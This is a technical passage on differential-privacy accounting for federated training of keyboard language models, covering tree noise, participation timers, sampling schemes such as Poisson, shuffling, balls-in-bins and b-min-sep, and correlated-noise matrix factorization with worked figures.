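| Sum | 47 | 128 |
| ρ at z = 7 | 0.48 | 1.31 |

The US English result also matches the published value. One block of 2,048 rounds accounts for more than a quarter of its ρ, because six participations fall inside it. If each block's contribution grew with c instead of c², the sum would be 82 instead of 128.

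The formula also reproduces the ρ of 0.81 that McMahan and Thakurta reported for the 2022 Spanish model. That model's 24-hour limit allowed six participations in six days, and Xu and colleagues report a separation of 313 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds the sum is 79, and dividing it by 98 gives 0.81.

At the German model's ρ of 0.48 and with four participations, independent noise would need a multiplier of only about 2.0, compared with 7 for the tree. But after 930 rounds, the independent noise in each parameter's running total would have a standard deviation of about 62C. With the tree it is about 16C, roughly a quarter as much, because the total then consists of five blocks. Newer noise patterns leave even less noise for the same guarantee.

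### Finding the worst case

Taking part as early as possible is not always the worst case. The Portuguese (Portugal) next-word model ran for 530 rounds with k = 8 and a separation of 54. TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_zcdp_single_tree*, which documents Google's public accounting code, defines separation as the number of rounds between participations, so the earliest possible participations are 55 rounds apart, at rounds 0, 55, 110, ..., 385. This schedule gives a sum of 174 and a ρ of 1.78, below the published 1.86.

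A device can produce a larger sum by sometimes waiting longer than the minimum separation. Participations at rounds 0, 55, 110, 192, 247, 384, 439 and 494 respect the same limits and give a sum of 182, and 182/98 is 1.86. Skipping ahead to rounds 192 and 384 lets the device fit two participations into the block 192–255 and three into the block 384–511. The German and US English sums are the same whether separation means the difference between round numbers or the number of rounds in between.

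Finding the worst case for each block size separately would overstate ρ. In the German run, a device's four participations could form two pairs within blocks of 256, which would contribute 8 instead of 6, but then the block 0–511 could not contain three participations. Combining the separate worst cases gives 49, which no device could reach.

Kairouz and colleagues avoid both errors with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. They split the rounds into blocks whose lengths are powers of two. For each block, they find the largest possible sum for every combination of the number of participations and the number of rounds that must stay empty at the block's edges. They then join neighbouring blocks and select the largest sum that keeps the required separation between participations.

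This calculation is slow for long runs, so McMahan and colleagues used the earliest possible participations for their simulated tree baselines, which they describe as giving a lower bound on the true sensitivity. They found that the bound was exact for the trees they considered, but the Portuguese model is a case where it is not, so a published guarantee needs the full calculation.

Xu and colleagues calculated k and b after training instead of assuming the worst case the schedule allowed. The German schedule allowed a fifth participation at round 848, which would have raised the sum to 55 and ρ to 0.56.

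### Changing one factor at a time

The next table starts from the German run and changes one setting in each row. The values after the first row are calculated from the formula and do not describe real training runs.

| Change | z | b | k | Sum | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German model as trained | 7 | 212 | 4 | 47 | 0.48 |
| Half the noise | 3.5 | 212 | 4 | 47 | 1.92 |
| Twice the noise | 14 | 212 | 4 | 47 | 0.12 |
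| One participation | 7 | – | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Two participations | 7 | 212 | 2 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Three participations | 7 | 212 | 3 | 38 | 0.39 |
| Four rounds in a row | 7 | 1 | 4 | 140 | 1.43 |
| Shorter separation | 7 | 100 | 4 | 60 | 0.61 |
| Longer separation | 7 | 300 | 4 | 37 | 0.38 |

**Noise.** Doubling the noise multiplier z divides ρ by four for any participation pattern. ε falls more slowly because it depends mostly on the square root of ρ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the textbook conversion gives ε = 7.1 for the German model and would give 3.4 with twice the noise.

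The formula does not include the clip norm, the model size or the number of participants per round, m. A larger m helps privacy only indirectly, by allowing a larger z. The population N is also absent, but it limits how long training can continue before people have to take part again.

The second participation more than doubles ρ, from 0.10 to 0.24, because it shares large blocks with the first. The third shares the block 0–511 with the first two, but the fourth shares no completed block with the others, so it adds less to ρ than the third.

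**Separation.** With k fixed at 4, ρ ranges from 0.38 when participations are 300 rounds apart to 1.43 when they fall in four consecutive rounds. With independent noise, ρ would be 0.04 in both cases. A system that uses tree noise therefore has to space out participations as well as limit their number. Google spaces them out with timers on the phones.

Training for more rounds raises ρ only slightly if everyone takes part once. Going from 930 rounds to 1,860 adds one level of blocks, which raises ρ from 0.10 to 0.11. ρ rises much faster when a longer run means people take part more than once. The next table keeps the separation at 212 and allows as many participations as fit. Its last column gives the noise multiplier that would hold ρ at 0.5.

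| Rounds | Most participations | Sum | ρ at z = 7 | z for ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 1 | 8 | 0.08 | 2.8 |
| 465 | 3 | 27 | 0.28 | 5.2 |
| 930 | 5 | 55 | 0.56 | 7.4 |
| 1,860 | 9 | 132 | 1.35 | 11.5 |

Doubling the run from 465 to 930 rounds doubles ρ, and doubling it again to 1,860 rounds multiplies ρ by 2.4. In longer runs, the largest blocks dominate the sum, and each doubling multiplies ρ by a factor closer to four.

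ρ can also jump when a large block completes. With the German model's b and k, it would stay at 0.48 up to round 1,023 and rise to 0.65 with one more round, which completes both the block 512–1023 and the block 0–1023. In return, the running total would depend on one portion of noise instead of ten. Kairouz and colleagues sometimes make this trade on purpose by adding empty rounds at the end to complete the tree. In their five-round example, three empty rounds raise the sum from 8 to 12.

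Starting a new tree periodically also limits the privacy loss from repeat participation. Participations in different trees share no blocks, so with one tree per pass over the data, ρ grows in proportion to the number of passes. However, the noise left in the total at the end of each tree stays in the model.

Kairouz and colleagues report the noise multiplier needed for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small images, at ε of about 23. It is about 7 with a new tree for every pass, about 12 with a new tree every 20 passes, and 32 with a single tree. Neither a new tree every pass nor a single tree came close to the accuracy of DP-SGD with random sampling at the same ε. Restarting the tree every 5 or 20 passes worked much better.

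### The best number of rounds at a fixed budget

With a fixed privacy budget, more rounds give the model more chances to improve, but once users begin to return, a longer run also needs more noise in every round, which lowers quality. In the last table, a run of 1,860 rounds needs more than twice the noise multiplier of a run of 465 rounds. If m stays at 6,500, the noise per participant rises from 0.0008 to 0.0018.

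During the first pass through the population, each round brings in new people, so stopping early would barely reduce the privacy loss. There is therefore little reason to stop during this pass while the model is still improving. The pass lasts about N/m rounds, or roughly 500 for the German model's estimated 3.24 million devices.

After the first pass, extra rounds no longer help the model pick out faint patterns. The signal-to-noise ratio for a pattern, given earlier, is αs√T/r. Under independent noise, k grows roughly as T/b, so r must grow in proportion to √T to keep ρ fixed. This cancels the √T in the numerator, so the ratio stays the same however long training lasts.

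A rough model shows where the best length comes from. Suppose that without noise, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks exponentially, as Ae^(−T/τ), where A is its starting value and τ is the number of rounds it takes to fall by about 63%. With a constant learning rate, noise keeps the loss above a floor proportional to r². At a fixed budget with independent noise,

r² = k/(2ρm²) ≈ T/(2ρbm²),

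so the floor rises in proportion to T. Write it as BT. The removable loss at the end of training is then about

Ae^(−T/τ) + BT,

which is lowest at

T = τ ln(A/(Bτ)).

With A = 4, τ = 200 and B = 0.0002, for example, the best length is about 920 rounds, which leaves a loss of 0.22. Stopping at 500 rounds leaves 0.43 because the model has not learned enough, and planning for 2,000 rounds leaves 0.40 because of the extra noise. Doubling the budget ρ halves B and makes the best run about 140 rounds longer. The best run also gets longer with a larger separation or more participants per round.

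Halving the learning rate doubles τ and halves B, so a run of twice the length ends with exactly the same loss. With a well-tuned learning rate, too many rounds may therefore waste computation without making the language model worse. The extra rounds still bring no gain in this simple model, and real runs are limited by time and the number of phones available. The published keyboard runs do not show where the optimum lies, because z stayed at 7 while ρ varied.

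A shorter run can reach the same quality with a much smaller ρ. Xu and colleagues trained a second US English model, with secure aggregation, for 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800. The separation between a device's participations was 622 rounds instead of 371, and no device took part more than twice. Both runs were compared with the same non-private model. Users picked the shorter run's suggestions 0.30% less often and the longer run's 0.39% less often, while accuracy was 0.15% higher for the shorter run and 0.11% higher for the longer one. The published ρ fell from 1.31 to 0.25.

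By the formula, cutting the run to 1,360 rounds at the old separation would have reduced ρ to about 0.51, and the longer separation accounts for the rest of the reduction. The formula gives 0.24 for the final setting. The difference from 0.25 probably arises because secure aggregation rounds each update to whole numbers, which slightly raises the sensitivity. The extra rounds in the longer run may still have been useful. Xu and colleagues suspect that the secure aggregation set-up brought in more phones per round, which would have helped the model learn in fewer rounds.

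### What the late rounds gained for Spanish

Extra rounds after the first pass must improve quality enough to justify the extra noise or the larger ρ. For example, Xu and colleagues trained their newer Spanish model for 1,900 rounds with b = 526 and k = 3. The sum for this model is 34, which gives the published ρ of 0.35.

The model was about as good at next-word prediction at round 1,240 as it was at the end of training, at round 1,900. But the extra rounds helped Smart Compose, which runs on the same model and offers a suggestion only when the model is confident enough. At round 1,240, Smart Compose offered suggestions 4.23% more often than with the previous Spanish model. By round 1,900, the increase was 9.51%.

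Those rounds also weakened the privacy guarantee only slightly. With the same separation, a run that stopped at round 1,240 would have a ρ of 0.33 if some device had already taken part three times, or 0.24 if none had taken part more than twice. The effect of the later rounds is small because the long separation left devices few chances to return. With Portugal's separation of 54 rounds, a device could have taken part another dozen times in 660 rounds.

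A run planned for 1,240 rounds could also have used less noise, keeping ρ at 0.35 with a noise multiplier between 5.9 and 6.8 instead of 7. For next-word prediction alone, the shorter run would probably have been better, since the late rounds brought almost no improvement. For Smart Compose, it would have missed more than half of the final gain, and reducing the noise by 3% to 16% seems unlikely to have made up for that.

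## Sampling without replacement and random sampling compared

Engineers can limit the privacy loss from repeat participation in two ways. They can bar each user from returning for a while, so that the server samples users without replacement during that time, or they can choose each round's participants at random and in secret. Gboard uses the first method, while training in a data centre can use either or both.

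### Timers on phones

Each phone that trains a Gboard model has a timer that prevents it from contributing again until a set time has passed. Xu and colleagues set this time in multiples of 24 hours to match the daily cycle in phone availability. The phones enforce the limit themselves, so Google's privacy guarantee covers only devices that apply the limit correctly. A device that failed to do so would weaken only its own guarantee.

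The timer is set in hours, but the privacy calculation uses the minimum separation b, which is measured in rounds. The number of rounds that fit into a day depends on how many phones are free and how quickly they finish, so Google can only work out b after training. For example, two Spanish models used the same 144-hour timer, but one had a minimum separation of 526 rounds and the other 349, probably because the second used secure aggregation, which slows training.

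The population also limits b. If each round uses m devices and no device may return for b rounds, those b rounds require bm different devices, so b cannot exceed N/m. The table lists this limit, calculated from the estimated populations and m = 6,500, beside the separation each next-word model reached.

| Model | Timer (hours) | b reached | Ceiling on b | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), 2022 | 24 | 313 | 647 | 0.81 |
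| Spanish (Spain), newer | 144 | 526 | 647 | 0.35 |
| Spanish (Spain), secure aggregation | 144 | 349 | 647 | 0.52 |
| German | 48 | 212 | 498 | 0.48 |
| US English | 48 | 371 | 2,000 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 144 | 909 | 2,553 | 0.45 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 48 | 54 | 127 | 1.86 |
| Spanish (Argentina) | 96 | 90 | 629 | 0.84 |

Most of these models stayed well below the ceiling. The US English model reached less than a fifth of it, so a longer timer could probably have given it a stronger guarantee. Xu and colleagues found that b generally grows in proportion to the timer until it nears the ceiling. But they could only estimate the population, and many things affect how fast training runs, so it was hard to choose the best timer in advance.

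If the timer is too long, most phones are waiting for it to run out and too few are available to fill a round. The server then has to wait for phones, so it completes fewer rounds per day. Because b counts rounds, lengthening the timer further no longer increases b and only delays the model.

### The improvement in the Spanish model

The 2022 Spanish model trained at about 14 rounds an hour. At that pace, a 144-hour timer would have kept each phone from taking part more than once in the 2,000 rounds. Training would then have needed 13 million different devices, about three times the estimated population, so it had to be slower with the longer timer. A separation of 526 rounds in 144 hours suggests about four rounds an hour, which is why a timer six times as long raised the separation, b, by only two thirds.

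Even so, ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35, and the new model's suggestions were slightly better. Besides the timer change, the new model also started from public pretraining and trained for 1,900 rounds instead of 2,000.

The formula for tree noise helps to separate these effects. Cutting the run to 1,900 rounds alone would have left ρ at 0.81, because the shorter run would still have completed every block that contributed to the old sum. Reducing the maximum participations from six to three at the old separation would have lowered ρ to 0.42, and the longer separation accounts for the rest of the drop. The longer timer probably caused both changes, since phones that wait longer also take part less often. Pretraining is not in the formula, although it can help a model reach the same quality in fewer rounds.

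### Why random selection lowers the privacy cost

The standard form of random selection is Poisson sampling. In every round, the software includes each of the N records independently with probability q, so a round has qN records on average. The gain in privacy from this random selection is called amplification by sampling.

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the training data includes Ana's record. The outsider measures the noisy sum along the direction of Ana's update, in units of the clip norm. Without her record, the measurement y follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation z. If she takes part in the round, the centre moves to 1. With sampling, it moves to 1 with probability q and otherwise stays at 0. Her record therefore multiplies the probability of seeing y by

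1 + q(e^((2y − 1)/(2z²)) − 1).

When the noise is large, the exponent is small, and eˣ − 1 is close to x. The expression is then almost the same as if Ana had taken part in every round with an update only q times as long. Since ρ grows with the square of the sensitivity, each round costs about

q² / (2z²)

instead of 1/(2z²). Over T rounds, the total is about Tq²/(2z²). Ana takes part about Tq times in that period, so if the outsider knew which rounds she was in, her cost would be about Tq/(2z²). Keeping the selection secret therefore reduces the cost by a further factor of q.

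The 10,000-step run by Abadi and colleagues, with q = 1%, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, is a good check on this rule. The rule gives ρ ≈ 0.031, which the textbook formula converts to ε ≈ 1.2, close to the 1.26 they reported. If the batches were known and each record participated 100 times, ρ would be about 3.1 and ε about 15.

The rule becomes much too optimistic when there is little noise. Huang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, gives the standard formula for the Rényi divergence under Poisson sampling. For α = 2, one round costs

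ln(1 + q²(e^(1/z²) − 1)).

At z = 4 this is within a few percent of the rule's prediction, q²/z². At z = 0.5 and q = 1% it is about 13 times the prediction. With so little noise, an outsider can often see that Ana took part, and sampling only makes this happen less often. The rule fails sooner for larger α, so no single value of ρ describes a sampled run. Privacy software instead tracks many values of α or the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

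### Why phones cannot use Poisson sampling

Poisson sampling requires the server to control every phone's chance of selection, but the server can choose only among phones that are idle, charging and connected at the time.

In the Spanish population of 4.21 million, a round of 6,500 would ideally give each phone a 0.15% chance of selection. But if only 20,000 phones were connected at four in the morning, each would have a chance of about 33%. By the q² rule, sampling would then reduce the privacy loss from that round about tenfold, instead of about 400,000-fold.

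The guarantee also has to hold for the phone that connects most often when few others do, and the server does not know in advance which phone that is. People tend to charge their phones at regular hours, which makes their participation easier to guess and so harder to keep secret.

### Shuffled data with a Poisson guarantee

Poisson sampling is inconvenient even in a data centre, which has all the records and can choose freely among them. It requires random access to datasets that may be too large for memory, and it produces batches of different sizes. Google's TPU chips require inputs of a fixed size, and some software has to recompile whenever the size changes.

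Most training software therefore shuffles the data, cuts it into equal batches and goes through them in order. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) points out that this method also lets engineers add DP to an existing training system without redesigning it.

It is an error to train on shuffled data but report the privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the true guarantee for one pass over shuffled data can be much weaker. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, still attribute this practice to most practical implementations, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large systems prefer shuffling for efficiency.

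Shuffling protects Ana's record less than random sampling does because its batches have a fixed size, so the other records help an outsider find hers. Suppose each batch has 100 records, Ana's record adds 1 to its batch's sum, and every other record subtracts 1. Her batch then sums to −98 and all the others to −100. If her record is blank, her batch sums to −99, which still stands out. The outsider only has to judge whether the unusual batch is 2 or 1 above the rest.

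If each record's place is independent of the others, the places of the other records don't reveal where Ana's might be. An outsider who knows all the other records' contributions can subtract them, but that leaves only a difference of 1 in a single batch, or no difference at all, and noise in thousands of other batches can hide it.

Shuffling can give a much larger ε than Poisson sampling. For one pass of 10,000 batches with z = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Huang's formulas give an ε of at most 3.9 under Poisson sampling. For shuffled batches, the method in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an ε of at least 10.99. If the outsider knew the order of the data, ε would be 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection in this case.

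*Scalable DP-SGD* extended the analysis to several passes and again found substantial gaps, even when the software reshuffles the data before every pass. The analysis gives only lower bounds on ε for shuffling, so the true guarantee could be weaker still. Some common software shuffles only within a limited buffer, which produces a less random order that this analysis does not cover.

Chua and colleagues also made Poisson sampling practical for large datasets. Their software randomly chooses which batches each record will join, and many machines then group the records by batch in parallel. To keep the batch size fixed, the software removes records from batches that are too large and fills small ones with blank records that have no effect. If the fixed size is well above the average number of records drawn, removal is so rare that it barely changes δ.

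Researchers compared shuffling with Poisson sampling by training models on 46 million advertising records to predict whether people would click. The two methods gave similar quality with the same noise. When ε was small, however, shuffling needed more noise for the same privacy guarantee and so produced worse models, even under the privacy estimate most favourable to it.

At large ε the order reversed, and shuffling did slightly better. Shuffling uses each record once per pass, while Poisson sampling can pick the same record several times and, in a run one pass long, leaves out about 37% of the records. This lowered quality in training without DP but made no noticeable difference with DP.

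Ertan and van Dijk proved that shuffling cannot make a run with very little noise private. If z is below about 0.27 for one pass of 1,000 batches, an outsider who sees every noisy update can tell whether Ana's record was present with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most about 28% each, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar limit applies to Poisson sampling. They conclude that strong privacy and high accuracy conflict under the standard worst-case assumptions. But their bound is on z, so larger batches can still reduce the noise per participant.

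Accounting can also go wrong when the software discards some updates. Huang examined a method that keeps an update only if a noisy test suggests that the model has improved. If Ana's record makes a batch more likely to pass, her chance of being in an accepted batch is higher than q. The original accounting ignored this effect. Under the q² rule, a chance 1.5 times as high would make the privacy loss 2.25 times as high.

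### Balls-in-bins and cyclic Poisson

Balls-in-bins sampling keeps most of the convenience of shuffling, but its batch sizes vary. Each record is assigned at random to one of the batches in a pass, independently of the other records, so it is used exactly once per pass. In the version for several passes, each record stays in the same batch position in every pass. With 300 batches per pass, a record assigned to batch 17 is used in rounds 17, 317, 617 and so on.

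In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found that balls-and-bins sampling gives privacy similar to or better than Poisson sampling in practical settings, with about the same model quality as shuffling at equal noise. They also proved that its privacy guarantee is better than shuffling's at every setting. Random check-ins, a 2020 proposal for federated learning, uses essentially the same sampling, but the privacy analysis relied on the theory of shuffling, which could not give a better guarantee. Phones would also have to be available in the rounds they picked.

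Combining random sampling with correlated noise is harder because the usual accounting for Poisson sampling adds up the privacy loss from separate rounds, which requires independent noise. Banded noise matrices, which limit how many rounds one contribution can affect, make the calculation manageable if no record is used again within that many rounds.

Cyclic Poisson sampling guarantees this separation by dividing the data into b groups. It takes a Poisson sample from group 1 in the first round, from group 2 in the second, and so on, returning to group 1 after b rounds. But each group has only N/b records, so the sampling probability must be b times as high to give the same batch size. For example, if the average participation rate is 1% and b = 51, each eligible record has a 51% chance of selection. This weakens amplification because an outsider can predict a record's participation much more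 easily.

### Random sampling with a minimum separation

Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, proposed a scheme that excludes only the records that have recently taken part. Each round has two steps:

1. Set aside every record used in the previous b − 1 rounds.
2. Include each remaining record independently with probability p.

The waiting time means that p has to be higher than the average participation rate p₀. After taking part, a record sits out b − 1 rounds and then waits 1/p rounds on average until it is selected again. For an average rate of p₀, the total must equal 1/p₀:

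1/p₀ = (b − 1) + 1/p,

which gives

p = p₀ / (1 − p₀(b − 1)).

With p₀ = 1% and b = 51, p is 2%, compared with 51% for cyclic Poisson sampling. A record takes part once every 100 rounds on average and is barred from 50 of them.

No records are barred at the start, so the first batch in this example would be twice the intended size. Dong and Ganesh avoid this by giving each record a made-up history, as if training had already been running for a long time. The scheme is ordinary Poisson sampling when b = 1 and balls-in-bins when p = 1.

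When there is very little noise, an outsider can almost see each participation, so the privacy loss depends mainly on how often a record takes part. The average number of participations is the same under both schemes, but the number varies less under b-min-sep, where its variance is that of cyclic Poisson multiplied by 1 − p₀(b − 1). Over 10,000 rounds in the example above, a record takes part 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 under cyclic Poisson and 5 under b-min-sep. Unusually frequent participation, which determines the privacy guarantee, is therefore rarer under b-min-sep.

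When the noise is very large, an outsider cannot detect individual participations. The privacy guarantee then depends on a record's average contribution to each round, which is p₀ under both schemes, so their guarantees become the same. Dong and Ganesh show that no sampling scheme can give a better guarantee in that limit.

Dong and Ganesh tested the schemes on CINIC10, an image dataset that extends CIFAR-10. Each run had 1,500 rounds and used each image five times on average, at ε between 0.5 and 8. The b-min-sep scheme gave the highest accuracy in almost every setting, beating cyclic Poisson by up to 2 percentage points and balls-in-bins by up to 4. At ε = 4 it was slightly behind balls-in-bins, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of its advantage may come from extra tuning, since they tried several separations for b-min-sep.

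They also applied it to a confidential production system that fine-tunes a model on about 14.7 million examples at ε = 10. Training runs for 7,200 rounds with b = 256 and about 1,800 examples per round. Cyclic Poisson chooses each batch from 57,600 examples, while b-min-sep chooses from over 14 million.

The change reduced the noise multiplier from 0.627 to 0.47 for the same guarantee. The variances here differ by only 3%, so the variance argument cannot explain much of the reduction. A more likely reason is that an example can take part in any of the 7,200 rounds instead of about 28 known ones. Dong and Ganesh expect the lower noise to improve model quality significantly but do not report a measurement.

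### Calculating the guarantee

Dong and Ganesh calculate the guarantee by Monte Carlo accounting, which estimates δ from random simulations. The software simulates training on data that includes Ana's record. For each simulated outcome y, it calculates the probability of y with her record, P(y), and without it, Q(y). It then averages

max(0, 1 − e^ε · Q(y)/P(y)),

which gives an estimate of δ for the chosen ε.

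Calculating P(y) directly is impractical because b-min-sep allows exponentially many participation patterns, so Dong and Ganesh work backwards from the last round. In each round, Ana's record is either left out and still available in the next round, or used and available again b rounds later. The software can calculate each round's value from the values for those two later rounds, which it already has.

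A random estimate of δ can be too low by chance, so they require the estimate to be at most half the permitted δ. This means adding slightly more noise than an exact calculation would need. At small ε, the extra noise was enough for cyclic Poisson to do better in their comparisons of accumulated noise. Without the estimation error, b-min-sep would have been better at every ε they tested.

More simulations reduce the slack but can require a lot of computation. For the production system, Dong and Ganesh ran 7.5 billion simulations for each noise level they tried, which took 300 CPU-days per level. They considered this small compared with the resources needed to prepare the data and train the model.

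Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026), in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, compute privacy guarantees for balls-in-bins sampling, which they also call random allocation, without simulation. They note that the earlier Monte Carlo method for this scheme needs a number of simulations proportional to 1/δ, so reaching δ = 10⁻⁸ takes 100,000 times as many as reaching 10⁻³. That method's guarantee also either holds only with high probability or requires training to stop at random in some cases.

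Two calculations give a definite upper bound. When each contribution affects only a few rounds, one of them computes the Rényi divergence exactly. Its running time grows by a factor of about α² for every extra round affected, so for wider noise patterns it drops the weaker links and adds a correction that keeps the bound valid.

The other calculation gives better bounds at small ε, where converting from Rényi divergence wastes some of the privacy budget. It replaces the true distribution of outcomes with a more pessimistic one whose rounds can be treated separately. Dong and Ganesh had rejected an earlier version because its bounds were too loose for their experiments. Neither calculation covers b-min-sep, so using that scheme still requires simulation.

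### Choosing a method for data centres and phones

Random sampling is usually better in a data centre, where records can be chosen in secret. With independent noise, Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size is practical, and its privacy accounting is well tested. With correlated noise, balls-in-bins did better for a single pass and b-min-sep for several passes in the comparisons by Dong and Ganesh. Cyclic Poisson may still be better when ε is small and each pass is short.

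For phones, the practical choice is a timer with correlated noise, which need not be worse than ideal random sampling with independent noise. In the newer Spanish run, which used tree noise with z = 7, the noise in each parameter's running total has a standard deviation of about 18.5C after 1,900 rounds. Independent noise would reach the same level with a multiplier of only about 0.42.

At that level, ideal Poisson sampling of the Spanish population would give a Rényi divergence of about 1.1 at α = 2, while the timer and tree guarantee at most 0.7. Sampling would give weaker privacy by this measure because each round has so little noise. A data centre can do better than either by combining random sampling with correlated noise.

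## Correlating noise between rounds

In DP-FTRL, the server subtracts part of each round's noise in later rounds, so less noise builds up in the running total of updates. The tree in the first DP-FTRL models cancels noise in a fixed pattern. Newer methods calculate how much noise to cancel in each round to minimize the error at the same ρ.

### Four rounds of training

Suppose in each of four rounds the server draws fresh noise Zₜ but adds Zₜ − ½Zₜ₋₁ to the sum of updates, which cancels half the previous draw. After round 4, the running total contains the noise ½Z₁ + ½Z₂ + ½Z₃ + Z₄. The variance of this noise is 1.75 times that of one draw, compared with 4 times for independent noise.

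This weakens privacy because later releases reveal something about earlier noise. An outsider who adds half of the first noisy sum to the second removes Z₁, leaving Z₂, the second round's updates and half of the first round's updates. If the outsider does the same for rounds 3 and 4, a person who took part only in round 1 leaves traces of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ clip norms, each covered by one independent draw. Their combined length is √(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64), or about 1.15, so the server must make every draw 1.15 times as large to keep ρ the same.

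The next table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the final total, with ρ held fixed. The unit is the standard deviation of one independent noise draw when each person takes part once.

| When the person takes part | Independent noise | Half of each draw cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Rounds 1 and 3 | 2.83 | 2.37 |
| Every round | 4.00 | 4.15 |

Cancelling noise between rounds helps less when users take part in more than one round, because the effects of their separate contributions overlap and add up. If every user takes part in every round, cancelling is slightly harmful.

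Cancelling too much noise also removes the benefit. If the server subtracted each draw in full, the final total would contain only Z₄, but one contribution would leave a full-size trace in all four rounds. Every draw would then have to be twice as large, so the final standard deviation would be 2 again.

### The matrix form

The same calculation works for any number of rounds and any pattern of cancelling. Let each row of a matrix X hold the sum of clipped updates from one round. Let A be the prefix-sum matrix, which has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, so that row t of AX is the running total after round t. Now split A into two factors, A = BC. (C here is a matrix, and lengths are in units of the clip norm.) Then

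B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z),

where Z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The left side gives the privacy guarantee, because the server protects CX with independent noise and multiplying by B is post-processing. In practice, the server follows the right side, adding C⁻¹Z to the updates and training as usual. Negative entries in C⁻¹ cancel earlier noise.

The sensitivity of C is the greatest length that one person's traces can reach under the participation limits, and ρ = sens(C)²/(2σ²). The noise in each running total has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the matching row of B. At a fixed ρ, the error is therefore proportional to

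‖B‖ · sens(C),

where ‖B‖ is either the root mean square of the row lengths, for typical error over the run, or the longest row, for the worst round. In the four-round example with one participation, the first measure gives 1.17 × 1.15 = 1.35, compared with 1.58 for independent noise.

Independent noise is the case where C is the identity matrix. For the tree, C has one row per block, with a one for each round in the block. The squared sensitivity of this C is the sum of squared participation counts calculated earlier, which is 47 for the German model.

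### Bands and buffers

Banded matrix factorization (BandMF) uses a computer search to find the C with the least error, but lets each contribution leave a trace in only a limited number of rounds, called the number of bands. If each person's participations are at least that many rounds apart, their traces never overlap, and k participations use exactly k times as much privacy budget as one. *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and made it work with the minimum separation that phones can enforce.

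Buffered linear Toeplitz noise (BLT) fades out the traces smoothly instead of cutting them off. The server keeps a few buffers, each of which is a decaying sum of past noise. In every round it takes three steps:

1. Draw fresh noise and subtract a weighted mix of the buffers from it.
2. Add the result to the round's updates.
3. Shrink each buffer by its own fixed factor and add the same result to it.

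McMahan and colleagues extended BLT from one participation per person to several. They published the settings for Gboard, which are only eight numbers for four buffers. In the version designed for a separation of 400 rounds, the first buffer loses half its contents in about one round, the second in six or seven, and the third in about 124, while the fourth hardly fades. One contribution leaves traces of 1, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.31 in its first four rounds.

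The methods differ greatly in memory use, because every stored noise vector is as large as the model. The next table is based on Gboard's 6.4-million-parameter models, with four bytes per number and runs of about 2,000 rounds. The error column instead uses the settings of the StackOverflow test described below.

| Noise pattern | Vectors stored | Memory | Error relative to BandMF |
|---|---|---|---|
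| Tree | 11 | 0.3 GB | about 1.45 |
| BandMF, 400 bands | 400 | 10 GB | 1 |
| BLT, four buffers | 4 | 0.1 GB | 1.06–1.08 |

The error given for the tree is that of a version that combines the blocks optimally, and the version used in production has higher error. Nobody knows how to run the optimal version without storing about one vector per round.

The memory needed for bands is a bigger problem for larger models. In *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML*, McKenna (2024) calculates that the stored noise takes up about a terabyte for a billion parameters and 256 bands. But training such a model privately already takes many machines, and each can generate and store its own slice of the noise because the calculation treats every parameter separately. With 1,024 machines, each stores about one gigabyte.

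McKenna also greatly reduced the computation needed to search for C. Each evaluation in the original search takes time proportional to T³, which makes the search impractical beyond about 10,000 rounds. Using the same pattern in every round allows runs of over a million rounds and raises the error by less than 2%.

### Wrong guesses about separation and length

Engineers must know the minimum separation b and the number of rounds T to search for a good C before training, but with timers on phones, they learn b only afterward. If they choose 400 bands and some phones return after 300 rounds, the traces of two contributions overlap for 100 rounds, and ρ rises above the planned value. Choosing fewer bands avoids this but gives up some of the noise reduction.

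McMahan and colleagues calculated how much a wrong guess about the separation between a person's participations affects error. For two participations per person, BLT had lower error than BandMF with 400 bands whenever the actual separation was below 390 rounds or above 700. BandMF was slightly better only when the guess was about right.

The penalty for an unexpectedly long separation is less obvious. With 2,000 rounds and a separation of 999, a person who participates three times must make their last contribution in one of the final two rounds. Under BLT, a contribution that late has a smaller total effect than an earlier one, because training ends before it can affect further rounds. BandMF doesn't benefit from this, because it scales its matrix so that a contribution in any round has the same total effect. In practice, it would be better to stop two rounds earlier, which rules out a third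 participation.

BandMF also cannot run for more rounds than it was designed for, because its matrix has no further rows. Engineers can design it for a longer run and stop early, but this makes the search slower. BLT and the tree can continue for any number of rounds, and the tree needs no guesses.

### Accuracy on StackOverflow

McMahan and colleagues compared the methods on next-word prediction with text from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In every run of 2,052 rounds, each user participated six times, exactly 342 rounds apart. The table shows accuracy on test data.

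| Noise pattern | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| BandMF, 342 bands | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, three buffers | 23.13% | 24.87% |
| Tree | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| BLT, two buffers, designed for one participation | 22.37% | 24.64% |

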